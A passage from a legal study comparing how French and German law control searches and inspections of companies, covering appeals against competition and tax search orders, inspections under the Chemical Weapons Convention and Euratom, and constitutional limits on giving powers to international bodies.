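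The Council accepted that an appeal does not automatically suspend a search, because a search would be ineffective if the company could halt it by filing an appeal, and because fighting tax fraud is an aim of constitutional rank. The judge hearing the appeal may still suspend the search if necessary, and can restore the company's rights in a later ruling.

In December 2011, however, the Council did not accept this reasoning for a procedure for selling goods that customs had seized, because the judge decided without hearing the owner and an appeal did not stop the sale. Presumably the cases differ because officials can return documents, while an owner cannot easily get back goods that have been sold. But officials still know what they read in the documents after returning them, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

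#### Canal Plus and Primagaz

The competition reform had a weaker rule for old searches. The law firm article *Le recours contre les ordonnances d'autorisation de visites et de saisies sanctionné*, from Soulier Avocats, explains that a company could challenge an old order before the Paris court of appeal only if it was also appealing there against the competition authority's final decision. A company therefore had to wait for that decision, and one that the authority never penalised could not challenge the order at all, which was the same problem as in Ravon.

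On 21 December 2010 the Strasbourg court found violations of Article 6 in cases brought by the broadcaster Canal Plus and the gas supplier Primagaz. The appeal offered under the transitional rule had not remedied the violations.

The rule also meant that the same Paris judges could decide both whether the original suspicion justified the search and whether the company deserved its fine. In the case of Veolia, a transport company, the search order dated from 1998 and the authority had since penalised the company. The Paris court thought it could disregard the later decision when reviewing the order. The Cour de cassation disagreed in three rulings between June and November 2011, holding that there was a reasonable doubt about the judges' impartiality. The law firm Soulier Avocats argued that judges could not be expected to forget one case while deciding the other, and concluded that separate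 panels now had to hear the two appeals.

#### Vinci

*Ravon* and *Canal Plus* were about whether companies had access to a proper court. The next case, *Affaire Vinci Construction et GTM Génie Civil et Services c. France* (Cour européenne des droits de l'homme, 2015), was also about what a court must do once it receives a complaint.

In October 2007 competition officials searched two construction companies that they suspected of rigging bids to renovate public hospitals. The judge's order authorising the searches contained 15 pages of reasons and covered only the companies' work on health-care buildings. Officials took many computer files and the complete mailboxes of some employees. The companies complained that much of this was irrelevant and that some of it was correspondence with their lawyers. They brought their complaint to the liberties judge, who at that time still heard complaints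 about competition searches.

The officials did not object to returning the lawyers' letters, but the judge refused all the companies' requests in September 2008. He considered that officials could seize such letters as long as they kept the contents from other people present at the search. The Cour de cassation upheld his decisions in April 2010.

On 2 April 2015 the Strasbourg court again found a violation of Article 6, because the companies had not had a full appeal against the order under the old rules. It rejected part of their Article 8 case. The court did not regard the seizures as "massive and indiscriminate", because officials had tried to limit the search and had provided copies of everything they took and an inventory with file names, origins and digital fingerprints.

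The Court still found a violation of Article 8 because the judge's review of the seizure was inadequate. The companies could not examine the files or discuss them with officials before the seizure, so they needed an effective way to challenge it afterwards. The judge had accepted that a lawyer's letter might be among the files, but had checked only whether officials followed the formal rules. He should have examined the disputed documents, decided whether taking them was proportionate and, if necessary, ordered their return. Where officials have copied computer files, the remedy must be able to ensure that the copies are completely deleted.

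The duty arises only when the companies identify particular documents and give reasons. A general complaint that officials took too much is not enough. A company that has had several mailboxes taken therefore has to go through its own copies quickly, because the deadline for a complaint in competition cases is only ten days.

French courts had already moved in this direction. In April 2013 the Cour de cassation ruled that a first president must check whether disputed files are protected correspondence with a lawyer, and must annul the seizure of those that are. It held that officials breach confidentiality when they seize such correspondence, even if they have not yet read it.

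### The same demand in other kinds of search

The 2008 reforms covered only tax, customs and competition searches. For other searches, companies had to litigate the same issue again, partly before the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel). An early example was the Council's *Décision n° 2013-357 QPC du 29 novembre 2013* (2013), on customs visits to ships.

#### Undeclared work

In March 2010 a judge in Besançon authorised police to search a transport company for evidence of undeclared work. A criminal court later convicted the company's director, Jacques J., of several offences, including hiring out workers illegally for profit, and gave him a suspended fine. He argued that the labour code was unconstitutional because it provided no appeal against the search order.

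As a defendant, he could contest the search at his criminal trial, and he had done so without success. But the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2014-387 QPC du 4 avril 2014* (2014) found that someone who was not prosecuted could challenge neither the search order nor the way police carried it out, and so struck the provision down under Article 16 of the Declaration.

According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2014-387 QPC du 4 avril 2014* (2014), the constitution does not guarantee a second level of court as such, but an appeal can be an essential safeguard if the first judge heard only one side. Judges issue almost all search orders after hearing only one side.

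*Séisme sur la procédure pénale* (2014), a comment in the legal weekly *La Semaine Juridique*, called the decision an earthquake and argued that its effects extended beyond labour law to police and judicial investigations as a whole. Police searches in general had the same gap, since people who were not prosecuted could not contest them.

The Council kept the provision in force until 1 January 2015 to give parliament time to replace it, and ruled out challenges on this ground to prosecutions that followed earlier searches. Jacques J. therefore won his constitutional argument but could not use it in his own case. In *Question écrite n° 62290*, a question to the labour minister, the member of parliament Cresta expressed relief that the power had not ended immediately.

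#### Planning inspections

According to Brillet's summary of *Halabi v. France* (2019), the Strasbourg court held that a planning inspection of a home violated Article 8 because officials had neither the occupant's consent nor a judge's authorisation, and the occupant had no effective remedy.

By then parliament had already changed the law, as the government had evidently expected the judgment. A housing law of November 2018 introduced the same two challenges as in tax cases, each with a 15-day deadline and no suspensive effect. Its one improvement on the tax model was to require that the notice to the occupant mention the judge's power to suspend or stop the visit.

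These safeguards apply to homes and to premises that include living space. Officials do not need a judge's order to inspect an ordinary office, so the company has no order to appeal.

Even where an appeal exists, the first president may have little to review, because an appeal court can hardly find that the first judge misapplied a test that the statute does not contain. The National Assembly had wanted the judge to check that the application was justified and that there was some physical sign of a breach. The Senate removed this requirement, partly because it thought judges would check applications anyway, and partly because it thought inspectors should not need a suspicion.

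BT Home's dispute with a coastal town concerned this law. The company challenged both the order and the inspection itself in December 2022, within two weeks of the inspection. The court of appeal in Aix-en-Provence rejected both challenges in June 2024.

Scholars disagreed about the reform. Some thought it brought French law into line with the Convention. Hugues Périnet-Marquet found the detailed procedure excessive because he knew of no obvious abuses by local officials. A. Meynaud-Zeroual, by contrast, objected that the judge's involvement made the visits more coercive, because officials could now overcome a refusal, and that parliament had widened the power at the same time. Both criticisms are plausible, and they show that a reform can improve the right of appeal while leaving occupants more exposed to inspections.

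#### Companies searched in someone else's criminal case

The most recent ruling in this line is Legrand, from April 2026, which concerned criminal searches whose results the competition authority could later use. Schneider Electric and the wholesalers Rexel and Sonepar joined the case. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2026-1190 QPC du 10 avril 2026* (2026), only the investigating judge, the prosecutor, the parties and an "assisted witness" (someone under suspicion but not formally charged) could ask a court to annul such a search, which left a gap for anyone else whose premises were searched.

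Article 802-2 of the Code of Criminal Procedure closed the gap on 25 March 2019 by letting other people apply to a liberties judge. As parliament adopted it, the article requires them to wait six months after the search to see whether a prosecution follows, and to apply within a year of learning of the search.

The Council let the older searches stand because the unconstitutional rules had governed every search by an investigating judge, not only those whose results went to the competition authority. Reopening the older searches would have put many criminal cases at risk.

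That concern is serious, but there were alternatives short of annulling every old search. In 2008 parliament had given taxpayers a late appeal, which each had to win on the facts. The Council could not itself write such an appeal into the law, but it could have left the competition cases open. The companies may still be able to take their case to Strasbourg, where the Council's finding that they had no remedy would help them.

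The Council also ruled against them on correspondence with lawyers, holding that no provision of the constitution specifically protects its confidentiality. The constitution does protect letters connected with the rights of the defence. For other legal advice, a company may do better to rely on the Convention, under which the Strasbourg court gives lawyer-client communications stronger protection.

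### What a challenge is worth after the search

A successful appeal against the order removes the basis for the whole search, so the authority can no longer use what it found, but a successful complaint about the search may achieve much less. In November 2013 the Cour de cassation held that the presence of protected documents among the seized files does not invalidate the seizure of the rest. If a mailbox contains 10,000 messages and ten are letters to a lawyer, the company may get those ten back while the authority keeps the others.

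In *Vinci* the government argued that this is enough, because an authority cannot use wrongly seized documents as evidence. It added that appeals without suspensive effect keep investigations short, which also benefits companies. The companies replied that by the time a court annuls a seizure, officials have read the documents and formed an opinion. The competition authority can also open a new case on its own initiative, without explaining what prompted it. The companies said it had not opened proceedings against them more than six years after the search.

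The value of annulment depends on what the company wants to protect. If the authority needs the documents to prove a cartel, annulment may end the case. If the company wants to protect a trade secret, getting the file back does not undo the disclosure. The company is also unlikely to be compensated for that, at least in Strasbourg, where the companies in *Ravon* and *Vinci* received no damages for the violation itself.

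It is hard to say how often companies win, because nobody seems to have published a success rate. Gazagne (2010), in a law firm's newsletter, mentions 82 challenges by companies in 2009 and highlights two Cour de cassation rulings on seized computer data. Both went against the companies, and in one the court overturned a decision from Nanterre to uphold the seizure of mailboxes. The court also overturned the appeal rulings in favour of Pegasus Farms and the LVMH companies.

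A ruling for a company reaches the Cour de cassation only if the authority contests it, so this sample leaves out annulments that the authority accepted. The cases therefore do not show that appeals are hopeless, but they do suggest that a company's win before the first president may not be final.

The remedy would be more useful if the search could go ahead but officials had to seal disputed files until a judge had ruled. The company could not then destroy the evidence, and the authority could not learn from documents it should not have. The European Commission does something similar in its competition inspections. Its staff search copied data on the premises, and if they run out of time, they take the remaining data away in a sealed envelope and open it with the company's representatives present.

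French officials can also seal files provisionally, but the Cour de cassation held in a June 2009 competition case that they may choose whether to do so. A company that wants disputed files to stay unread therefore has to persuade the officials during the search or get the supervising judge to instruct them.

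## How international arms inspectors enter private plants

International inspectors already visit private factories in Germany and France under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. The ban would be hard to police without inspections, because ordinary companies make many of the ingredients. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint ink but can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. The 193 member states therefore have to open their chemical industries to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

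The Convention binds states but not companies. Germany had promised access to plants it did not own, so it needed an implementing act that obliged companies to let the inspectors in and complied with Article 13 of the Basic Law. France had to do the same under its own constitution.

### Routine and challenge inspections

In routine inspections under Article VI of the Convention, inspectors visit plants that the state has declared, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. The German foreign ministry's translation, *Übereinkommen über das Verbot der Entwicklung, Herstellung, Lagerung* (Auswärtiges Amt, 1994), titles the article "activities not prohibited under this Convention".

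How often they come depends on the chemicals, which the Convention sorts into three schedules according to risk. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Ausführungsgesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 13. Januar 1993* (1994), the government's bill for the German implementing act, summarises the rules:

- Plants that produce Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group, undergo systematic inspections, and inspectors also monitor them with instruments.
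- Plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals above certain quantities receive at most two inspections a year.
- For plants that produce large quantities of Schedule 3 chemicals or certain other organic chemicals, the limit is two inspections a year per plant and 20 per country.

The OPCW must give at least 48 hours' notice of a Schedule 2 inspection, and 120 hours' notice for Schedule 3 and the other organic chemicals.

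Under Article IX, a member state that suspects another of a breach can request a challenge inspection. Inspectors can then go anywhere in the suspected country, including a warehouse or office where no chemicals have ever been declared. No state made such a request in the Convention's first 25 years, so the detailed rules are largely untested.

The deadlines run from the moment the inspectors land at the point of entry, usually an airport:

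| Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the inspected state which site the inspectors want to see |
| Within 12 hours after arrival | The state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| Within 24 hours | The state accepts the boundary that the other state drew around the site, or proposes a different one |
| Within 36 hours | The state brings the inspectors to the boundary |
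| Within 108 hours | The state gives them access inside it |
| Up to 84 hours from then | The inspection takes place, unless the state agrees to an extension |

Negotiations over the inspection boundary can last up to 72 hours before inspectors get access. The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority of all its members.

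### The clause on searches and seizures

Under general treaty law, a state cannot use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a limited exception for challenge inspections. Paragraph 41 of Part X of its Verification Annex obliges the inspected state to allow the greatest degree of access, taking into account any constitutional obligations on property rights or on searches and seizures. The United States pressed for such wording because the Fourth Amendment to its constitution restricts searches, but Germany and France can use it too.

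A state that relies on the clause to give inspectors less than full access must still make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion by other means, and it may not use the clause to hide a breach. If a German court refused to allow a search of a locked laboratory, Germany would have to offer something else, such as purchase records or a look through the door.

Because there is no matching clause for routine inspections, Germany had to write its act so that they would not need a judge's approval. The Constitutional Court's 1971 ruling on entry rights made this possible.

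### What the German act allows

The act dates from 2 August 1994. Parliament reworked much of it thirty years later, in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (2024), but left the rules on night visits, homes and searches alone. The requirements become stricter as the intrusion grows:

| What inspectors want to do | In which inspections | What the act requires | Does it name Article 13 as restricted? |
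|---|---|---|---|
| Enter and look round business premises in business hours | All | The visit must be necessary for the inspection | No |
| Enter business premises at other hours, or enter a home | Challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use | An order from the head of the escort team and, at least for homes, an acute danger | Yes |
| Search | Challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use | An order from the regional court, or from the head of the escort team if there is danger in delay | Yes |

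The last column follows the Constitutional Court's 1971 scheme, under which an ordinary visit in business hours does not restrict Article 13.

During business hours, inspectors may question staff, read files and records, and use the equipment that the Convention permits. They may also take samples if either the company or the head of the escort team consents, so the company alone cannot prevent sampling. Since 2024 they may check the stocks of Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals against the books. They can presumably enter at night if a plant runs around the clock, since its business hours never end.

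The duty to tolerate these inspections originally fell on whoever held the land or rooms. In 2024 parliament extended it to the plant's operator. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (2023), the bill for the amendment, explains that the holder and the operator are not always the same person. The government did not want a lease or ignorance of the Convention to obstruct an inspection.

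The monitoring instruments fit the court's 1971 conditions less well. The court's reasoning was about people who visit, and an inspector would have to leave when the plant closed, but the instruments can stay in a Schedule 1 plant around the clock. The act also does not name Article 13 in connection with them. Still, few companies will object, because only plants that need a licence for Schedule 1 work have to accept the instruments.

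#### What the company has to do

Besides admitting the inspectors, a company must appoint a representative who can give instructions within the company and make decisions on its behalf. At a Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 plant, it must produce its records for the current year and the previous three years within three hours of the inspectors' arrival. If the head of the escort team asks, it must instruct its staff to answer the inspectors' questions truthfully and in full.

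The company may keep part of the site closed, but must then show by documents or other means that it does not use that part for anything the Convention prohibits. Until 2024 the act had no rule for unconvincing explanations. Now the company must grant access if the head of the escort team is not satisfied.

Suppose an inspector on a routine visit asks about a locked storeroom and the head of the escort team orders the company to open it. Such an order comes close to a search without a judge. It is still an inspection if the manager unlocks the room and the inspector looks at the shelves, but it becomes a search if the manager refuses and an official breaks the lock to look for undeclared drums. The act gives no power to search in a routine inspection. The authorities can fine the company, but they would need a different legal basis to search the storeroom by force.

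If an inspection does not achieve its goals, the 2024 amendment requires the company to resolve the open questions and accept another OPCW visit. The German authority may also check on site whether the company has corrected the problems. The amendment applies the usual inspection rules to the OPCW's visit but sets no hours for the German authority's check. A court would probably interpret the provision as limiting that check to business hours, since entry at any time would not meet the 1971 conditions.

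#### At night and in homes

The rule on night visits lets inspectors enter business premises outside business hours "as well as" homes "to prevent" acute dangers to public safety and order. The wording makes it unclear whether the danger requirement applies to both or only to homes. In its 1994 reasons for the rule, the government mentioned the danger only for living quarters.

The stricter reading fits the constitution better, because the 1971 ruling exempts only visits during business hours from paragraph 7. A visit after hours therefore requires a danger. The government drafted a similar rule more carefully in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Ausführungsgesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 24. September 1996* (1998), the bill to implement the nuclear test ban treaty. The bill clearly requires an acute danger before inspectors may enter business premises after hours, and it lets them enter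 a home only to search it, not to look round.

The requirement of an acute danger may offer little protection in practice. According to the 1994 reasons, such a danger exists when there is a suspicion that the Convention has been broken and inspectors need access to carry out a challenge inspection. But every challenge inspection begins with such a suspicion, so on this view almost all of them would meet the requirement. A hidden store of nerve agent would certainly be an acute danger, but a foreign government's suspicion might rest on weak evidence or a political quarrel, and a German court could reasonably want to know more before letting inspectors into somebody's flat.

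#### Searches

Under the act, the regional court (*Landgericht*) of the district decides whether to allow a search. It sits one level above the local court that signs orders in criminal cases. The judge needs facts that justify assuming the search will turn up evidence of a breach of the Convention's central duties. This resembles the stricter test that section 103 of the Code of Criminal Procedure sets for people who are not suspects.

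Suppose that another state suspects a pesticide maker near Leipzig of keeping an undeclared ingredient for nerve gas in a rented warehouse. The inspectors land in Frankfurt at eight on Tuesday morning:

1. By eight that evening, German officials must be recording every vehicle that leaves the warehouse.
2. By eight on Wednesday evening, they must have brought the inspectors to the boundary of the site.
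3. By eight on Saturday evening, the inspectors must have access.

No judge is involved when a company lets inspectors into its warehouse during business hours. If the manager refuses to open a locked room, the team escorting the inspectors has to go to the regional court, which may have days to decide.

If there is danger in delay, the head of the escort team can order the search. The team would need specific facts to justify this. That is hard under the Convention's timetable, because officials have been watching the gates since Tuesday. It would be easier if they saw staff pouring the contents of the drums down a drain.

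The 2024 amendment also lets inspectors examine private cars leaving the site, which the old text excluded. They may do so only if there is danger in delay, the head of the escort team orders it, and facts point to evidence of a breach. A car is not a *Wohnung*, so Article 13 does not require a judge here.

### The escort team

Since 2024, a German escort team must accompany every OPCW inspection in Germany. The old rules allowed exceptions, but the government concluded from experience that the team was always necessary. The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) provides the team for routine inspections. For a challenge inspection, the foreign ministry decides whether the site is mainly civilian or mainly military. BAFA leads the escort at civilian sites, and the armed forces' verification centre leads it at military ones.

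The inspectors cannot give orders to a German company. They make requests to the head of the escort team, a German official, who turns the requests into orders under German law. The act states that the inspectors are "authorised" to enter, question and read, which, taken literally, would give officials of an international organisation direct power over the company. The Deutscher Bundestag paper of 1994 rejects that reading because the Convention has not transferred any sovereign powers to the inspectors, and the reasons for the nuclear test ban act repeat this explanation almost word for word.

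An OPCW inspector may, for example, ask to see a company's production log for March. If the company hands it over, no further step is needed. The inspector's request does not bind the company, but if it hesitates, the head of the escort team can order it to produce the log. That is an ordinary administrative order from a German authority.

This arrangement keeps the inspection subject to the rights in the Basic Law. A company can lodge an objection (*Widerspruch*) against the order and then sue in the administrative courts, as it could with an order from the labour inspectorate. The arrangement also avoids the harder constitutional question of how far Germany may give foreign officials powers of their own.

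Neither an objection nor a lawsuit suspends the order. The government justifies this by citing the treaty deadlines, since a company that could delay an inspection by filing a complaint might prevent it or influence its result. Before deciding on an objection, the authority must also let the foreign ministry comment, so that the decision takes into account diplomatic concerns and the need for a uniform reading of the Convention.

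The company can get a delay only by urgently asking the court to suspend the order under the general rules of German administrative procedure. The court would weigh the company's interest against Germany's interest in meeting its international commitments, which the government argues in its stated reasons is the weightier of the two. A company might still succeed if the order plainly exceeded the inspectors' mandate, for example by covering the recipe for a product unrelated to the Convention. Otherwise, it would have to seek a ruling afterwards that the order was unlawful.

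The escort team is also supposed to protect the company. It must take account of the company's legitimate interests as far as the circumstances allow, especially the protection of confidential data, and ensure that the inspectors follow the rules that protect the company, such as the ban on needlessly disrupting production. The head of the team therefore has two duties that can conflict. Germany wants to be seen to comply, and ordering generous access carries little risk for the state, while the company risks exposing its secrets.

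The law partly makes up for this through liability. Inspectors have immunity, so a company would struggle to sue them or the OPCW. Germany is liable for the damage instead, as if its own officials had caused it. The 2024 amendment extended this liability to breaches of confidentiality by OPCW staff, if the information came from a German declaration. The Deutscher Bundestag paper of 2023 reports that no damage from such a breach has come to light since the Convention took effect in 1997. This is only partly reassuring, because a company may never learn how a competitor obtained its process.

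#### What reaches the prosecutor

An inspection checks whether Germany is complying with the Convention. The government stresses in its reasons that the inspectors do not investigate anyone's criminal liability. But BAFA and the verification centre, whose officials accompany the inspectors, may pass on what they learn for the prosecution of crimes under the act, crimes under export and weapons law and, since 2024, any other crime of considerable significance.

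Because the act explicitly allows these further uses, a company could not rely on a narrow statutory purpose as the house painter did. People can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them or close relatives. Under the 1998 reasons, the matching right in the test ban act is narrow. Only individuals, not companies, have this right, so if one engineer declines to explain a discrepancy, the authorities can ask a colleague. Nobody can use it to keep the inspectors out, because it excuses people from actively helping but not from tolerating the visit.

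### What a refusal costs

A company that refuses to allow an inspection faces a fine of up to 20,000 euros. The 1994 bill set a maximum fine of 50,000 marks, about 25,600 euros, and a prison term of up to five years if the refusal was likely to seriously harm Germany's foreign relations. The 2024 amendment removed that crime.

The government made the change because it considered prison disproportionate for what were essentially breaches of administrative duties. It also thought the threat of prison unnecessary, because resistance was "not to be expected" and the police could overcome any that occurred.

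The second reason matters more to a company with something valuable to protect. A maximum fine of 20,000 euros would hardly deter a large manufacturer trying to protect a process worth millions, and French law allows fines up to fifteen times as high for a company that obstructs competition officials. The act works because the state can enforce the escort team's orders, so a company that locks its gate will pay the fine and the inspectors may still get in.

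BAFA itself can also demand information and documents from companies that have to report chemicals or need a licence, and its staff can enter their business premises during business hours. The 1994 reasons describe entry as the most severe of these powers and rule it out for regular checks. BAFA should use it only if there are doubts about a particular company that comparing data would not settle. This national supervision is meant to catch mistakes before another state notices them and demands a challenge inspection.

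### An act waiting for its treaty

The implementing act for the nuclear test ban treaty uses the same legal structure for a very different kind of inspection. Inspectors may take measurements, record seismic activity and drill for radioactive samples. The escort team comes from the federal geological institute, or from the armed forces' verification centre at defence sites. Searches again need an order from the regional court. The 1998 bill provides for fines of up to 50,000 marks, and for up to five years in prison if a deliberate refusal is likely to seriously harm foreign relations. Parliament later dropped this kind of penalty for chemical inspections.

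None of these inspection powers is in force yet. They take effect on the day the treaty does, and several of the 44 states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Only the part of the law that makes it a crime to cause a nuclear explosion applied from the start. The government wanted the inspection rules ready so that Germany could meet its obligations from the first day, though it said an inspection in Germany was unlikely.

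### France

France implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention through law 98-467 of 17 June 1998, whose provisions are now in the Defence Code. The Convention entitles every inspected state to send officials with the inspectors. France, like Germany, uses an escort team, so the company deals with the French state as well as the OPCW.

The Convention leaves French law to determine when a judge must authorise access. The Constitutional Council's rulings on other inspections suggest that parliament can require the operator of a declared plant to admit inspectors to its business areas for a routine visit, and can punish a refusal, as it does with visits by competition officials. No judge is needed as long as the operator cooperates. If the operator refuses, a statute that let the state enter by force without involving a judge would be hard to defend.

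A challenge inspection raises the question sooner, since it can reach private homes and companies that have never dealt with chemicals. A French judge could do little to test the suspicion behind it, which might come from another country's intelligence service. The judge could still check that the request falls under the Convention, that the address matches the inspectors' mandate and that the officials stay within that mandate. The judge should be able to decide quickly, as the same-day order in the BT Home case suggests.

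Parliament passed the law ten years before *Ravon*, and the 2008 reforms did not cover chemical inspections. If a judge authorised a forced chemical inspection and the company had no full appeal afterwards, it could make the same complaint in Strasbourg that Ravon did. The treaty's tight deadlines would be a weak defence, because an appeal need not delay the inspection.

### Nuclear inspections

Companies that handle nuclear material have much less room to object. Germany and France both belong to Euratom, the European nuclear community. The European Commission sends inspectors to check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its declared use. Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty gives them access "at all times" to all places, data and people connected with the material, as far as the checks require it.

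National officials may accompany Euratom's inspectors if their government asks, but must not delay the inspectors. They do not have to turn the inspectors' requests into national orders, because the right of access comes from the treaty itself.

If somebody opposes an inspection, Article 81 requires the Commission to apply to the president of the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg, rather than to a German or French judge. The president has three days to decide whether the inspectors may enter by compulsion. If there is danger in delay, the Commission can issue the order itself and submit it to the president afterwards. The national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get in.

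| | Chemical weapons inspections in Germany | Euratom inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Who can give the company binding orders | The German head of the escort team | The Commission or the president of the Court of Justice |
| Hours | Business hours, with exceptions in challenge inspections | At all times |
| Which judge decides | A German regional court, before a search | The president of the Court of Justice, after opposition |
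| Which places | Declared plants, or any place in a challenge inspection | Places connected with nuclear material |

Euratom's stronger powers are easier to justify because they affect fewer people. A nuclear plant operator has chosen a business that the state licenses and supervises at every step, and it already has to account for its material. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can reach a company that had no reason to expect inspectors. Euratom's checks also exclude material meant for defence, which matters a lot in France.

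The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also carries out inspections. Germany has renounced nuclear weapons and must accept checks on all its nuclear material, which the IAEA conducts jointly with Euratom. Under an additional protocol in force since 2004, the agency can ask to see further places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if its inspectors are already on the site. France has nuclear weapons and gives the IAEA access only to the civil facilities it has offered for inspection.

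### The record so far

Germany is one of the member states that OPCW inspectors visit most often, because of its large chemical industry, according to a 2023 Deutscher Bundestag paper that gives no number. Some of the visits are to check on old chemical weapons found in Germany, not to inspect private industry. France and Germany are each subject to a ceiling of 20 inspections a year for the largest group of private plants. Worldwide, the OPCW planned about 240 industry inspections a year before the pandemic.

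The German government's account mentions no company that refused an inspection or went to court over one. It is plausible that none did, because a routine inspection is short, the company knows which chemicals it covers, and a manufacturer that depends on licences has little to gain from a quarrel with BAFA. The government also discussed the burden of the 2024 amendment with the chemical industry's association, and most of the new record-keeping duties match what inspectors already expected to see.

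Past cooperation is weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a challenge inspection. The companies that have cooperated ran declared plants and had years of practice. A company that had never declared anything, and that another state accused of making weapons, would have far more reason to contest the escort team's orders in court.

Nuclear safeguards have produced at least one lawsuit. In 1990 the Commission put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a company in Lingen in north-western Germany, under temporary administration after it mistakenly exported enriched uranium to the United States. The company sued, and the Court of Justice dismissed the case in 1993. The company was challenging the penalty, not the inspectors' right to enter the plant.

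## Foreign officials and the limits on handing over state power

When OPCW inspectors visit a German chemical plant, the German escort team gives the company its binding orders. Euratom's inspectors need no such intermediary because the treaty itself gives them access. Outsiders can therefore hold powers of their own on German and French soil, but the two countries limit those powers differently. The German limit depends mainly on who can give the company a binding order, while the French Constitutional Council has objected even to foreign investigators who could not give orders.

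### Treaties and transfers under the Basic Law

Under Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, parliament must approve a treaty by federal statute if the treaty regulates Germany's political relations or concerns matters of federal legislation. Article 24(1) lets the Federation transfer sovereign powers (*Hoheitsrechte*) to international institutions by statute. An institution with such a power can bind people in Germany directly, without a German authority first implementing its decision.

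Germany used only Article 59 to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen* (1994), the government's bill to approve the treaty, cites both of that article's grounds but not Article 24. This fits the government's view that the inspectors received no sovereign powers. The upper house, which represents the states, also had to agree, but only because the inspectors' privileges affected taxes that go partly to the states and municipalities.

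If a future treaty let inspectors give orders directly to companies, parliament would need Article 24 too. *Zum Begriff der Souveränität und zur Übertragung von Hoheitsrechten* (2023), by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, reports the majority view that one statute can usually serve both purposes. The paper adds that Germany may transfer individual powers but never its authority as a whole, and that it must belong to the institution that receives them and have some say in it.

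### The Eurocontrol case

The leading case on Article 24 concerns Eurocontrol, an organisation in Brussels that Germany, France and four other states founded in 1960 to manage flights above 7,500 metres. It set charges for its services and billed the airlines. Several German holiday airlines objected, but the German administrative courts ruled that only Belgian courts could hear the dispute. The airlines complained to the Constitutional Court that this violated Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, which guarantees the right to go to court against a public authority.

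The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaints in *Eurocontrol I* (BVerfGE 58, 1) on 23 June 1981. It read "public authority" in Article 19(4) as German public authority. Eurocontrol had an authority of its own, even though Germany had helped to create it. Otherwise every international body operating in Germany would count as German, since none can operate there unless German authorities at least tolerate it. The judges also feared that an organisation could not work properly if the courts of each member state applied different standards to it.

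The court insisted that state power be transferred only by statute. A transfer changes who may exercise power under the constitution, so it is in substance a constitutional amendment, which a minister cannot make by order.

Parliament had approved Eurocontrol's work in the upper airspace, but the organisation also collected charges for flights lower down, under later agreements that parliament had not approved in a separate act. The court accepted this because a single bill for the whole flight was a narrow, technical addition to powers Eurocontrol already had, and because a 1970 statute had expressly provided for it. An essential change to the original programme would have needed a new statute.

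The same reasoning would limit an international inspectorate. If parliament had let it enter declared sites to check records, its member states could probably adjust the forms and procedures later without going back to parliament, but they could not add a power to search undeclared offices.

Parliament also may not use Article 24 to undermine the basic structure of the constitution, which includes the core of the fundamental rights and effective protection by courts. Judicial protection need not match Germany's in every respect, since other states would hardly accept German procedure as the standard for a joint organisation. The court found the protection in the Belgian courts adequate. Those courts fully examined disputes over charges, and the airlines could still ask a German court whether the German rules behind the charges were constitutional.

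The court also noted that Eurocontrol could not enforce its bills itself and had to take legal steps to collect them. An airline could therefore argue its case before it lost anything. A company facing a search is in a worse position because inspectors see its files before a later lawsuit can help. A treaty that offered only such a lawsuit would therefore be harder to defend.

### Could international inspectors search without a German judge?

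The Constitutional Court has not had to decide whether parliament could give an international inspectorate its own power to search companies. The difficulty is that Article 13(2) requires a judge's order, but the 1981 ruling placed international institutions outside the group of authorities that German courts must control.

The court has since changed part of that position. In its 1993 ruling on the Maastricht Treaty, it held that its task of protecting basic rights in Germany is not confined to acts of German authorities. Later rulings focus on the duties of German institutions. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *2 BvR 1961/09* (2018) concerned a European School, one of the schools that EU states run jointly, mainly for the children of EU staff. According to parliament's research service, that ruling obliges the state to secure the minimum rights protection that the Basic Law requires. The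 government and parliament must also use their influence to keep an institution from falling below that minimum.

Complainants have found this minimum hard to use. The 2018 complaint failed because it did not show in enough detail that a basic right had been violated. In *Eurocontrol II* (1981), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that Eurocontrol's staff had to take employment disputes to a tribunal of the International Labour Organization.

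It is unclear whether the minimum includes a judge's order before a search. The drafters wrote the requirement into the constitution itself, which suggests that it does, but the Basic Law allows searches without a judge in urgent cases, so the requirement is not absolute. A treaty that gave the decision to an independent international judge, as Euratom inspections do with the president of the EU's Court of Justice, would have a good chance of being upheld. A treaty that let the chief inspector order searches would be much more vulnerable.

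The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. Germany's act on cooperation with the ICC gives the court's staff a limited role in gathering evidence in Germany (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2002). They may attend when German officials gather evidence for the court, and may suggest questions or further steps. On special request, they may also question people and inspect places on their own, by arrangement with the German authorities. Only German authorities may use coercion, and they must follow German law. A search normally requires an order from a higher regional court (*Oberlandesgericht*).

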